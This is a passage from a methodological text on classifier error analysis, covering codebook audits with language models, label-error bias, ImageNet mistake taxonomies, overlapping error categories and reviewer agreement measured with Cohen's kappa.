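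The audit first uses a development set to select the class with the lowest F1, if it is clearly worse than the next one, and the class with the largest gap between precision and recall, if that gap is clearly different from zero. A confusion matrix then shows which other classes the model confuses with the selected ones. For each major pattern of confusion, a person reads five documents, or up to ten if the source of the confusion remains unclear, compares each with the codebook, the reference label and the prediction, and reaches one of four verdicts.

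| What the reviewer finds | Verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the reference label | Model error | Leave the rule alone and improve the model |
| The rule clearly supports the prediction, or similar documents have different reference labels | Reference-label issue | Re-examine the labels and leave the rule alone |
| The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and clearer wording would settle the case | Codebook defect | Rewrite the rule |
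| Only a new criterion, absent from the existing definition, would settle the case | Substantive issue | Refer the question to experts in the subject |

Tai and Li rewrite a rule only if the same flaw appears in most of the documents reviewed for that pattern. They make one change at a time and test each version on held-out documents, whose results do not influence later changes. Reviewing only five documents can mislead, however, because a flaw that caused only 30% of a pattern's errors would still appear in at least three of five randomly chosen documents about 16% of the time.

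#### Political violence in Pakistan

The codebook in the first case sorts short news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model, labeled 573 development reports. The "Other" class had the lowest F1, 0.404. The model labeled 42% of the "Other" reports correctly and mislabeled 30% of them as assassinations.

The review found two defects in the codebook. The entry for "other" mainly described what did not belong there. The entry for "assassination" included any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. Tai and Li rewrote "other" to cover events outside every other class and reports with too little information about the attacker and target. They limited "assassination" to victims who had been deliberately targeted. These are the results on 1,045 held-out reports.

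| Class | F1 with original codebook | F1 with revised codebook | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.535 | +0.031 to +0.185 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.771 | +0.005 to +0.090 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 | −0.027 to +0.088 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.731 | 0.734 | −0.011 to +0.017 |

"Riot" improved although its definition stayed the same, probably because the model stopped putting some riots under "other". The average hardly changed because other classes got worse. For example, F1 for "government attack on civilians" fell from about 0.47 to 0.40 (calculated from the published precision and recall).

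The screening had also selected that class because the model found only 46% of its development examples. Here the reviewers blamed inconsistent reference labels. A report that police had destroyed four hideouts of a militant commander was labeled "attack on civilians", while a report that helicopters had destroyed at least three militant hideouts was labeled "attack on non-state combatants". The model predicted an attack on combatants for both, and for four similar reports with equally inconsistent labels. No definition could have reproduced these labels, so Tai and Li left the definition unchanged.

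The verdict is debatable. If the codebook does not make clear whether an empty hideout is a civilian target, that defect may have caused the inconsistent labels. The fix would then be a clearer rule and new labels.

A better model does not necessarily solve such problems. Tai and Li also tested a smaller model that other researchers had trained on labeled reports of this kind. Its overall F1 on the development reports, weighted by class size, was 0.784, compared with 0.748 for Llama with the revised codebook. But its F1 on "other" was only 0.232, compared with 0.569 for Llama.

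#### Claiming credit after European summits

The second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and merely describing. Llama used "descriptive" too often. Of the 70 statements it labeled descriptive, 29 had a different reference label. The review traced this to contradictory rules. One rule classified statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while another allowed statements about future actions to count as claiming credit.

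People also seem to have had trouble with this codebook. The original coders reached an agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled some questions in discussion without writing down the answers.

Under the revised rule, a "must" or "should" statement counts as descriptive only if it credits nobody in particular. On 321 held-out statements, F1 rose from 0.589 to 0.653 for sharing credit and from 0.709 to 0.748 for claiming it. It fell from 0.623 to 0.605 for "descriptive", and the average over the four classes rose from 0.651 to 0.679.

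#### Trying the revisions on another model

Tai and Li repeated both audits with Gemma-4-31B, another openly available model. On the Pakistani reports, Llama had wrongly put nine assassinations under "other", and Gemma made the same mistake on eight of them. This could point to a fault in the codebook or the labels, but language models often share errors for other reasons, as the earlier multiple-choice results show. The revisions written for Llama also helped Gemma, whose held-out F1 rose by 0.052 for "other" and 0.080 for "riot", and this is stronger evidence of such a fault.

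On the summit statements, Gemma's main problem was instead that it tended to treat credit a politician shared with others as credit claimed for the politician's own country. Adding a rule for such statements raised Gemma's held-out F1 for sharing credit by 0.044. The same rule lowered Llama's F1 for that class by 0.029 and its average F1 over the four classes by 0.035. Llama had not had this problem, and it applied the new rule too broadly.

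In the development results, both models' averages had changed in the opposite direction, with the new rule raising Llama's by 0.024 and lowering Gemma's by 0.030. Chance could explain the reversal, since there were only 172 development statements and the intervals for both changes include zero. The reversal also makes the difference between the models less certain than the held-out results suggest. Either way, a team should test a revised codebook on the model it plans to use.

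A higher F1 means only that the model reproduces the reference labels better. Tai and Li note that having people independently apply the old and new versions would better test whether the new wording is clearer.

### The bias from checking only the errors

Reviewers usually find wrong labels while reading misclassified examples, so they correct only labels that differ from the classifier's predictions. This makes the classifier look better than it is.

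Suppose a cat detector gets 20 of 1,000 images wrong, and six of the 20 have wrong labels. Correcting those six lowers the error rate from 2.0% to 1.4%. But the detector may have made the same mistake as the annotator on some of the 980 images that count as correct. If it did so on five of them, correcting those labels too would bring the total back up to 19 errors and the error rate to 1.9%.

Ng recommends considering checking both groups but admits that 20 images are much easier to examine than 980. He considers the bias acceptable for a team that only wants to build a product, but not for an academic paper or for anyone who needs an unbiased measure of accuracy. Checking a random sample of the correct predictions takes less work than checking them all, but a small sample may find few or no wrong labels. In the example, a sample of 100 would miss all five wrong labels 58% of the time.

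The bias can also distort comparisons between classifiers, since correcting the labels on one classifier's errors gives that classifier an advantage over the others. This may have affected a result in the study of ten test sets, where Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on the ImageNet images for which workers had preferred the suggested label. When the corrected labels replaced the original ones, the large model NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

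One explanation in the paper is that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes, which would fit the "desktop computer" results. However, the suggested labels came from ResNet-50, so an image was included only if workers preferred ResNet-50's prediction to the original label. This favored ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably also ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the whole test set.

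Using several models to choose the images reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label, without asking raters, whenever all their models predicted it. Models trained on the same labels can share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

The safest procedure is to have people check a random sample of labels without seeing any predictions. The held-out set needs the same treatment as the development set, or the two error rates will not be comparable. Someone outside the development team should check the held-out labels so that the developers don't see those examples.

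### When people disagree for good reason

People can disagree over a label even when it isn't wrong. Of the 725 "label errors" that workers confirmed among the film reviews, 552 were reviews on which no answer had a majority. Many of those reviews may have been mixed. The reference labels come from the reviewers' star ratings, so a label can correctly record the writer's opinion even if readers can't agree on it from the text.

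The usual ways of combining people's answers can hide such cases. A majority vote turns a three-to-two split into the same label as a unanimous decision. Beyer and colleagues used a method that estimates how often each rater is wrong and gives less weight to unreliable raters. This works well for questions with a right answer, such as whether a picture contains a hammer. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, the method could treat people who consistently take offense as unreliable.

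If a disagreement disappears when people take more time or look up an unfamiliar class, somebody probably made a mistake, but if it disappears when they receive a clearer rule, the definition was at fault. A disagreement that ends through discussion is harder to interpret, because people can reach a consensus when one of them is more persuasive. For example, the experts who reviewed ImageNet labels for Northcutt and colleagues initially agreed on 77% of the images and settled the rest together.

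If the disagreement persists, the reviewer should record how people's answers split and keep these examples apart from the classifier's clear mistakes. The summit codebook, for instance, doesn't specify whether politicians claim credit just by describing a good outcome they helped bring about. Rereading the statements can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the researchers want "claiming credit" to mean. They could choose a convention and count departures from it as errors, or accept either label, as in the new ImageNet labels for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

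## Defining the error categories

Once a team has set aside examples with wrong labels or unclear classes, it needs categories for the remaining errors, and its counts will depend on how it defines them. Suppose 40 of 100 misclassified photographs have poor lighting, and two reviewers count them correctly. One uses a single lighting category, finds 40 errors in it, and may propose working on lighting. The other separates "too dark", "glare" and "strong shadow", finds 15, 15 and 10, and may decide that something else matters more.

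### Where categories come from

Reviewers can derive categories from a theory, build them up from the errors, or extend a published scheme. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) describes these three approaches for programs that generate text.

One group of researchers based its error categories for conversation programs on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The researchers defined errors as violations of these expectations. When categories come from a theory, they are set before anyone reads the errors, so reviewers are less likely to shape them around a favorite explanation and can report that some kind of error did not occur. But a theory designed for people may lack categories for mistakes that only machines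 make.

To build categories from the errors, a reviewer writes a short note on each one and then groups the notes, by hand or with a clustering program. The resulting categories fit the data and can include kinds of error nobody expected, but they also fit the sample too closely. A rare kind of error that is missing from the sample gets no category, and the notes cover only what the reviewer noticed. Van Miltenburg and colleagues warn that goals and expectations can lead people to overlook some kinds of error, and suggest writing both down before starting.

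Extending an existing scheme saves work and makes the results comparable with earlier ones. Researchers in machine translation have done this repeatedly, adding, merging and dropping categories. But a borrowed scheme makes distinctions that were needed for another task, and they may not suit the new one. There may also be little published material to borrow from. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had planned to assemble a general list of errors from published papers on text generation, but too few papers described the errors. They checked three conferences and found 71 papers that could have included an error analysis, but only five did.

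A sensible compromise for most teams is to start with a borrowed or theoretical list of categories, put errors that don't fit under "other", and build new categories from those errors.

### What a usable definition contains

Even "blurry" needs a definition, because two reviewers can easily disagree about a photograph with a sharp lion and a blurred background. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend guidelines that include a definition of each category, examples, and borderline cases with an explanation of where they belong. For the cat detector, the entry for "blurry" might look like this.

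| Part of the definition | Entry for "blurry" |
|---|---|
| Test for membership | At the size the classifier receives, the outline of the animal's eyes is not sharp |
| Example inside | A lion photographed from a moving car |
| Example outside | A sharp lion in front of a blurred fence |
| Rule for borderline cases | If the eyes are hidden, judge the outline of the body |

The test relies on something a second reviewer can look for. "Blurry enough to confuse the classifier" would not work, because it assumes that blur caused the error, which is what the analysis is supposed to investigate. The size at which the reviewer views the photograph matters because software usually shrinks it before passing it to the classifier, and fine detail visible on the reviewer's screen may be lost.

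Some properties are much easier to define precisely than others. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the whole ImageNet validation set and tagged the objects. The tag "crowd" applies when an image contains five or more objects of the same class. "Dominant" applies to objects that a person notices immediately, which the annotator has to judge. Annotators can settle a disagreement about "crowd" by counting again, but they have no similar check for "dominant."

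The same project shows why a team should expect to rewrite its definitions. Volkov and colleagues had assumed that earlier studies of ImageNet's faults would let them write reliable rules in advance, but their seven trained annotators kept finding cases the rules did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. The team added a tag for toys, drawings and other imitations. An instruction to label every visible object also failed, because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide and the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. The annotators then had to recheck finished images against the final rules.

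Even in a review of only 100 errors, if the definition of "blurry" changes after the 60th, someone has to reread the first 60. It takes less work to have two people sort the same 20 errors first, compare their answers and fix the wording of the definitions before the main review. They can use agreement statistics for the comparison if the sample is large enough.

Every scheme also needs a residual category, usually called "other". Without one, reviewers push odd errors into the nearest named category and inflate its count. The team should report how large "other" is and what the errors in it look like. If it holds 30 of 100 errors, a remedy for every named category would still leave those 30. The codebook for political violence in Pakistan showed that defining "other" only by what it excludes is not enough. It also helps to separate errors the reviewer can describe but has no category for,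 which belong in "other", from errors the reviewer cannot describe, which belong in "cannot tell".

### Sorting by input, prediction, cause or remedy

Even well-defined categories can divide the same errors in quite different ways, depending on what they describe. The five errors below are invented.

| Photograph | Input | Prediction | Presumed cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry lion on concrete | Blurry | Great cat as house cat | Background | Collect more varied photographs |
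| Sharp lion on concrete | Sharp | Great cat as house cat | Background | Collect more varied photographs |
| Sharp panther in a tree | Sharp | Great cat as house cat | Too few panthers in training | Collect more varied photographs |
| Sharp house cat in dry grass | Sharp | House cat as great cat | Background | Collect more varied photographs |
| Blurry house cat on a lawn | Blurry | House cat as dog | Blur | Blur some training photographs |

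Sorting by input puts the blurry lion photo with the blurry house cat photo. Sorting by prediction puts the lion with the panther, and sorting by presumed cause puts the lion with the house cat in dry grass.

*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper about language models, distinguishes four levels: individual failures, the named categories that researchers choose, the hidden failure modes that those categories are meant to approximate, and the interventions available to engineers. Each row of the table is an individual failure. Anyone can check the categories in the input and prediction columns, but the cause column is an attempt to name the hidden failure modes, which a reviewer cannot observe. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently measured how faithfully published categories reflect those modes.

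Input categories, such as the pose and lighting tags in *ImageNet-X*, do not depend on the classifier, so a reviewer can also apply them to correct predictions, calculate error ratios, and reuse the tags for the next model. Prediction categories come straight from the confusion matrix and take no extra work, but they cannot be compared by error ratio, because a category such as "great cat as house cat" contains only misclassified photographs and its error rate is always 100%.

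Categories that name an error's cause are potentially the most useful, but they are also the easiest to get wrong. Van Miltenburg and colleagues advise against calling errors in generated text "hallucinations" or "omissions", because these words describe what happened inside the program, which a reader can't determine from the text alone. For example, if a player scored three goals but the match data record only one, even a perfect program would write a false report. A reviewer who labeled the error a "hallucination" would be blaming the program for a mistake in the data.

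A category can also be clear but explain little about why the errors occurred. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study of 14 language models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in which two error messages, AssertionError and NameError, covered 86% of the failures. Python produces these messages automatically, so reviewers have nothing to disagree about. But an AssertionError on such a problem normally means only that the program gave a wrong result on a test. The cause may be a misinterpreted problem, a bad algorithm or an unhandled special case.

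Remedies tend to cut across the other categories. In an example from *The Architecture of Errors*, giving a language model a Python interpreter can remove errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, list handling and dates. If category *i* accounts for a share p_i of the errors and the remedy removes a fraction r_i of that category, the remedy removes

p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2 + … + p_n r_n

of all errors, provided that each error belongs to only one category. Suppose arithmetic accounts for 12% of the errors, unit conversion for 6% and dates for 4%, and the interpreter removes three quarters of the arithmetic errors and half of the others. It removes 9% + 3% + 2% = 14% of all errors, which may be more than a remedy for any single larger category would remove.

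Adding a second remedy for the same category may not help much. When there are several remedies, the formula that Arbuzov and colleagues use counts only the most effective one for each category. If a calculator and a Python interpreter both fix arithmetic errors, for example, the formula counts only the more effective of the two.

### The remaining mistakes on ImageNet

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan et al., 2022) is one of the most thorough efforts to sort errors by hand, and it covers two leading image models. The first, ViT-3B, has about three billion parameters and made 676 apparent mistakes.

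Five reviewers voted on the 676 apparent mistakes and discussed those they disagreed on. They set aside 298 of them, or 44%, because the prediction was correct, the image was ambiguous or the reference label was faulty. They sorted the remaining 378 mistakes into four categories. The second model was Greedy Soups, which averages the weights of several trained versions of a network.

| Category | Meaning | ViT-3B | Greedy Soups |
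|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The model confuses two very similar classes | 242 (64%) | 172 (69%) |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | The image shows something that has no ImageNet class, and the model predicts a similar class | 54 (14%) | 26 (10%) |
| Spurious correlation | The model predicts something that is absent but often appears with what the image shows | 52 (14%) | 32 (13%) |
| Non-prototypical | The object is an unusual example of its class | 30 (8%) | 19 (8%) |
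| Total | | 378 | 249 |

A later paper, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024), presents a program that assigns these categories and gives an example of each. A French horn labeled as a cornet, another brass instrument, is a fine-grained error. The out-of-vocabulary example is a picture of a coral reef with two butterflyfish, a species that has no ImageNet class, and the model predicts "rock beauty", a similar-looking fish. In the spurious correlation example, the model predicts "ski" for a person in a ski mask in front of mountains, although there are no skis. The non-prototypical example is an oddly shaped whistle that the model classifies as perfume.

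Greedy Soups made about a third fewer mistakes than ViT-3B, and fewer in every category, but the proportion of mistakes in each category was similar for both models. This suggests that the categories apply to more than one model. It does not show that they are the right categories, because models with similar weaknesses of some other kind would also tend to produce similar proportions under the same definitions.

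The four categories do not all describe the same aspect of an error. "Non-prototypical" describes the photograph, while "fine-grained" describes how closely the predicted class resembles the correct one, so an unusual French horn misclassified as a cornet would fit both. "Spurious correlation" names a presumed cause, because the reviewers could not tell from seeing the mountains whether the model had relied on them.

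"Fine-grained" also explains less than its 64% share suggests. The label means that the confused classes are alike, but it doesn't identify why the model failed to separate them. Such errors could come from faulty training labels or from small details lost when software shrinks the image. Vasudevan and colleagues assigned all 378 mistakes to the four categories, whereas Peychev and colleagues, using stricter written rules, left 62 of them uncategorized.

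The reviewers also rated each mistake as major or minor, and judged about 40% to be major, meaning obviously wrong to a person. Recording severity separately from category is a good idea because a team may care more about ten absurd predictions than about a hundred confusions between similar breeds.

The mistakes were spread thinly over many pairs of classes. With 1,000 classes, the confusion matrix has 999,000 cells for errors, and 378 mistakes can fill at most 378 of them. Looking at the fullest cell, which worked for the cat detector, would have revealed very little here. Broader categories such as "fine-grained" grouped mistakes from different cells.

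### ImageNet-M and newer models

Vasudevan and colleagues selected 68 images from the major mistakes for a test set called ImageNet-Major, or ImageNet-M. People find the correct answers obvious, so a good model should get nearly all of them right, but the leading models of 2022 fell far short of that.

Each image in this set is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so a few images can change a score noticeably. The images were also chosen because leading models failed on them, so those models were bound to do badly. A newer model with different weaknesses could score much better while making just as many obvious mistakes on other images.

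Results for newer models on larger sets of corrected labels better indicate how many mistakes remain, although they do not show how many of the 68 images those models would now classify correctly. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) uses new labels for 31,250 validation images from 625 classes, leaving out most of the animal species that only experts can tell apart. In 16,177 of these images, the annotators found objects of only one class, which matched the original label. These images should have few label errors and little ambiguity about which object to name.

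| Model | Type | Accuracy on these images |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Image classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 96.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version tested) | Matches images with text | 92.6% |
| GPT-4o | Multimodal language model | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 77.8% |

Even EVA-02 got about 590 of them wrong. Some of these may be label errors. When annotators re-examined difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, they adopted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. That version of GPT-4o was from August 2024, and current language models may do much better.

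The ranking changes on the 1,894 images where the annotators found a single class that differed from the original label. GPT-4o was right on 38.3% of these and EVA-02 on 26.8%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the habits behind the original labels, which raises its score on the old test but lowers it on the corrected one. Reviewers who sorted its errors by the old labels would therefore miss some of its mistakes and count some correct answers as errors.

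### Categories as executable queries

Five people sorted the ImageNet mistakes, relying on their own understanding of terms such as "very similar" and "unusual". Errudite, the tool Wu and colleagues built for their 2019 study of a question-answering program, replaces such terms with queries that a computer can run. For example, "long question" becomes "the question has more than 20 words".

A query combines parts of an example, such as the question, the reference answer and the prediction, with properties that software can calculate. These include length, parts of speech, the type of a name or number, and how many words two passages share. The category "distracted by another item of the right type" consists of four conditions:

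- The reference answer is a name, date, number or similar item.
- The text contains other items of the same type.
- The predicted answer is also of that type.
- The prediction shares no words with the reference answer.

Errudite runs the query on every example, including those the program answered correctly. Reviewers can also add the conditions one at a time and watch the accuracy change. With the first three conditions, the program's answer was exactly right 88% of the time, compared with 79% when a text merely contained a possible distractor. The accuracy is higher partly because the third condition removes many wrong answers, namely those of the wrong type. The fourth condition leaves only errors.

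#### Making published categories precise

Wu and colleagues used the tool to test how clearly published error categories were defined. The developers of the question-answering program had sorted 50 of its errors by hand in 2016. Ten people experienced with such programs read the published descriptions and wrote queries to reproduce two of the categories on the whole validation set.

One category was "imprecise answer boundaries", in which the program finds roughly the right place but selects too many or too few words. Participants rated their own accuracy in capturing this category at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but their versions of it covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors, with an average of 30.9%.

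Two of the definitions show how this happened. One participant allowed the start and end of the prediction to each be up to two words away from those of the reference answer, which covered 22.1% of the errors. Another required an F1 score above 0.7, which covered 13.8%. F1 here measures how many words the two answers share. If the reference answer is "1996" and the prediction is "in 1996", the prediction is off by one word and meets the first definition. But only half of its words are in the reference answer, so its F1 is 0.67 and it fails the second. If the prediction leaves out the first three words of a ten-word answer, it fails the first definition, but its F1 is 0.82 and it meets the second.

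Both definitions are reasonable readings of "imprecise boundaries". The queries still depend on the participants' judgement, but anyone can see its effect by running both and looking at the errors on which they differ. A published table with a single percentage for the category would hide the choice of definition.

The participants were less sure about errors that supposedly required combining several sentences. They rated their own queries at 2.8 out of 5, mainly because they found the original description too vague. The queries covered 13.5% of the errors on average.

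#### What queries cannot express

"Paraphrase" was even harder to define. Wu and colleagues wrote its query themselves and asked participants how well it matched the published description. The average rating was 3.1 out of 5, and participants who gave low ratings thought the category itself was too fuzzy to formalize. Six of the ten participants disagreed with the original example. Some thought "paraphrase" meant that the question and the relevant sentence express the same idea in different words, while others thought it meant that the predicted answer rephrases the correct one.

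Choosing one of these meanings would define the category, but a query would still need a way to recognize the examples that belong in it. Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two sentences mean the same thing. "The bill passed" and "The bill never passed" share most of their words but contradict each other, while "Parliament rejected the law" and "The bill was voted down" share almost none but can describe the same event. It is similarly hard to tell from word counts and grammatical tags whether a question requires outside knowledge or a film review is ironic.

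The limitation is more obvious with images. A program can easily measure brightness, but detecting an "unusual pose" requires either human tags or another classifier, whose mistakes would affect the category. Text queries have a milder version of this problem, because the software that tags names and parts of speech sometimes gets them wrong. If it doesn't tag "Murray Gold" as a person, the distraction query will miss the error about the *Doctor Who* theme.

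Queries work best for properties that can be identified from the wording of the text. One participant suspected that the program tended to choose sentences that shared many words with the question but did not contain the answer, and a query found this pattern in about 18% of the errors. For properties that are harder to identify from the wording, a team can run a broad query and have a reviewer read random samples of the examples it selects and of those it leaves out. The team can then estimate how often the query disagrees with the written definition and report that figure beside the size of the category.

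## When categories overlap or reviewers disagree

An error count can depend on one person's judgment. Lee, Agarwal and Kim (*Why Do Deep Neural Networks Still Not Recognize These Images?*, 2017) randomly sampled 400 ImageNet errors from a combination of five networks with an error rate of 3.29%. One observer looked through all the images, proposed five categories, and then went through the images again to sort them. In the category names, GT stands for "ground truth" (the reference label) and PC for "predicted class".

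| Category | Meaning | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Similar labels | The reference label and the prediction mean nearly the same thing | 61 |
| Not salient GT | The labeled object is present but not prominent, and the predicted object is present too | 87 |
| Challenging images | Even people find the object hard to recognize | 43 |
| Incorrect GT | The reference label is wrong | 79 |
| Incorrect PC | The predicted class is wrong | 130 |

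The categories "similar labels", "not salient GT" and "incorrect GT" all cover problems with the labels or the scoring. They contain 227 of the 400 errors (57%), and Lee and colleagues consider the networks' answers correct in these cases. "Challenging images" describes the photographs. The largest category, "incorrect PC", contains 130 errors, but its name only restates that the networks were wrong and doesn't explain why.

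Lee and colleagues add that most images in this largest category have unusual lighting or motion blur, and they suggest training on artificially distorted images. However, they do not count the blurry images in any category or check how common blur is among correctly classified images, so the five counts do not support this suggestion, though it may be a good one.

Several categories can apply to the same image. One of the "challenging images" shows a bandage that looks like bacon. If the networks called it bacon, the predicted class was also incorrect. Moving all 43 challenging images to "incorrect PC" for this reason would raise that category's total to 173. A photograph of a desk can show several objects whose ImageNet classes are nearly synonymous, so it could count as "similar labels" or "not salient GT". If an annotator labeled a flute as an oboe and the networks called it a trombone,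 both the label and the prediction are wrong. The paper gives no rule for such cases, so a second observer could have reached quite different totals without misjudging any image.

### Counting errors that fit two categories

Suppose a reviewer examines 100 errors. The photograph is blurry in 50 of them, and the classifier has confused two similar classes in 60. Both problems appear in 30 errors. Of the rest, 20 have only blur, 30 have only class confusion, and 20 have neither.

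When an error fits several categories, the reviewer can tick all of them, as in Ng's spreadsheet, or use a priority rule, a fixed order that decides which single category the error gets.

| Method | Blurry | Similar classes | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick all that apply | 50 | 60 | 20 | 130 |
| Priority rule, blur first | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Priority rule, similar classes first | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

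A priority rule makes the counts add up to 100 by assigning all 30 shared errors to one category. Blur is the largest category when it has priority, but only a third the size of "similar classes" when that category has priority, even though the reviewer saw the same things in the photographs.

A priority rule can also invalidate Ng's ceiling, the largest share of errors that fixing a category could remove. If the rule ranks similar classes above blur, the blur category contains only 20 errors, but fixing blur might remove as many as 50. A team that took 20 as the ceiling could reject a project that might have halved the error rate. A category's count is a valid ceiling only when reviewers tick every category that applies to each error.

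Another option is to create a separate category for errors with both properties. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) does this for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. It gives a separate category to detections with both the wrong class and a badly placed box, which an earlier tool had counted as classification errors. This works well for two properties and loses no information, but five properties can combine in 32 ways, and most of those combinations would contain very few errors.

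### How many errors a fix would remove

Complete counts of the overlap are not enough to predict how many errors fixing blur would remove. Suppose that blur and class similarity fully account for the 80 errors that have one or both properties. Fixing blur would then remove the 20 errors that have only blur, but its effect on the 30 that have both depends on how the two factors combine.

| How the factors combine in the 30 shared errors | Fix blur only | Fix similar classes only | Fix both |
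|---|---|---|---|
| Either factor alone is enough to cause the error | 20 removed | 30 removed | 80 removed |
| The error occurs only if both are present | 50 removed | 60 removed | 80 removed |

If either blur or the leopard's resemblance to a jaguar is enough to cause the error, the classifier would still misclassify a sharp photograph of the same leopard. If the error needs both factors, removing the blur corrects it, because the classifier can tell the two animals apart in a sharp photograph. The shared errors are probably a mixture of these two cases, so fixing blur would remove somewhere between 20 and 50 errors. It could remove fewer than 20 if the classifier got some of the blurry photographs wrong for an unrelated reason.

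In the second row, blur accounts for 50 errors and similar classes for 60, which correctly adds up to 110 even though there are only 80 errors. *The causal pie model*, a paper that applies an idea from epidemiology to biology, gives the example of the lights in a house, which need bulbs, wiring, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Removing any one of the five turns off the lights, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. The first row matches a different situation that *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes for diseases, in which several separate combinations of factors can each be enough to cause the illness. A pie chart of errors by cause fits neither situation, because its shares have to add up to 100%.

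The order in which a team corrects the factors affects how much each appears to contribute. If either factor alone is enough to cause an error, fixing blur first removes 20 errors and fixing similar classes next removes 60. In the opposite order, fixing similar classes removes 30 and fixing blur removes 50. In both cases, the second fix removes the errors that have both factors. If those errors occur only when both factors are present, the first fix removes them instead.

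Bolya and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind in a toolkit for COCO, a standard object-detection dataset. The toolkit simulates correcting error types one at a time, leaving each corrected while it measures the next. When they swapped the order of two corrections for one detector, the apparent contribution of "background" errors, in which the detector reports an object where there is none, shrank dramatically, even though the number of such errors had not changed. Part of the reason is that each remaining false detection affects the toolkit's accuracy measure more once most of the others are gone.

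*TIDE* instead corrects each error type separately, always starting from the detector's original output. Bolya and colleagues argue that this matches what developers face, since nobody eliminates every misplaced box before starting on the wrong classes. This method is better for choosing the next project, but it can hide errors that need more than one fix. In the first row of the table above, the separate fixes remove 20 and 30 errors, but doing both would remove another 30.

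### When a priority rule decides the result

Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, measured how often a priority rule determined the category. The study tested three Polish language models on tasks that required software tools, such as a weather lookup, and compressed each model to six different sizes. An automatic checker attached one or more tags to each failed task. A program then sorted the failures on 25 tasks involving arithmetic by applying these rules in order:

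1. If the final answer was wrong, the failure was arithmetic.
2. Otherwise, if a message had the wrong format, it was a protocol failure.
3. Otherwise, if the answer was missing or the tool calls were wrong, it was "tool fixation".

For the PLLuM model, the program put 130 of 140 failures under arithmetic, but only 39 of the 140 had tags from a single category. In 90 cases a wrong answer came with tags for tool fixation, and reversing the order of the rules would have changed the category of 101 failures, or 72%. Across PLLuM and the other two models, only 92 of 353 failures, or 26%, had tags from a single category. Prejzner therefore describes PLLuM's failures by counting the tags directly, which does not depend on the order of the rules.

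A run with two tags sometimes had only one cause. One of the other models often wrote a tool's name in the wrong field of its message. The software rejected the message, so the run received a protocol tag. The tool then never ran, so the run also received a tag for tool fixation. Because the protocol failure led to the other, the priority rule gave the more useful category. Independent evidence for this came from a small program that rewrote the faulty messages and turned five of six failed runs into successes. The six runs came from only three different tasks, so the result is suggestive rather than precise.

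A priority rule for overlapping categories is easiest to defend when its order follows a known chain of events. If the order is just a convention, the team should recount with the order reversed and trust only the conclusions that hold under both orders.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Reviewers can also disagree because a definition is vague or because one of them overlooked something. To find out how often this happens, two people sort the same errors without seeing each other's answers. The simplest measure is the share of errors on which they agree, but they would agree on some even if they assigned categories at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

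κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For each category, p_e includes the product of the shares of errors that the two reviewers put in it, and these products are summed over all categories. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. The error consistency formula given earlier is the same formula applied to whether two classifiers are right or wrong.

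In this invented example, two reviewers look for two properties in the same 100 photographs.

| Property | Both tick | Only one ticks | Neither ticks | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Reflection | 2 | 20 | 78 | 80% | 79% | 0.05 |

The reviewers agree on 80% of the photographs in both rows. But for reflections, each reviewer ticked 12 photographs, and only two were the same. Nearly all their agreement comes from photographs that neither ticked. A team planning to work on reflections would not know which photographs to examine.

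Estimating kappa precisely takes a fairly large sample. With 100 errors, a kappa of 0.60, like the one for blur, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.76. With 20 errors, the interval would be about 0.25 to 0.95, which is too wide to establish that a set of categories is reliable.

A reviewer may not even agree with their own earlier answers. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), one annotator tagged the errors in the same 90 machine-written descriptions of video clips twice. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two rounds was 0.66 for phrasing borrowed from English, 0.26 for "wrong action" and 0.19 for "missing name". Each figure is based on a few dozen tags at most, except for one category with 64, so the exact values are uncertain. They are still a reason to be careful with results from a single reviewer, such as the five ImageNet counts above.

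Reviewers can agree on a category and still be wrong about the cause. If two reviewers both blame blur whenever they see it, their kappa will be high even if the real cause is the background.

### Sorting ImageNet errors by fixed rules

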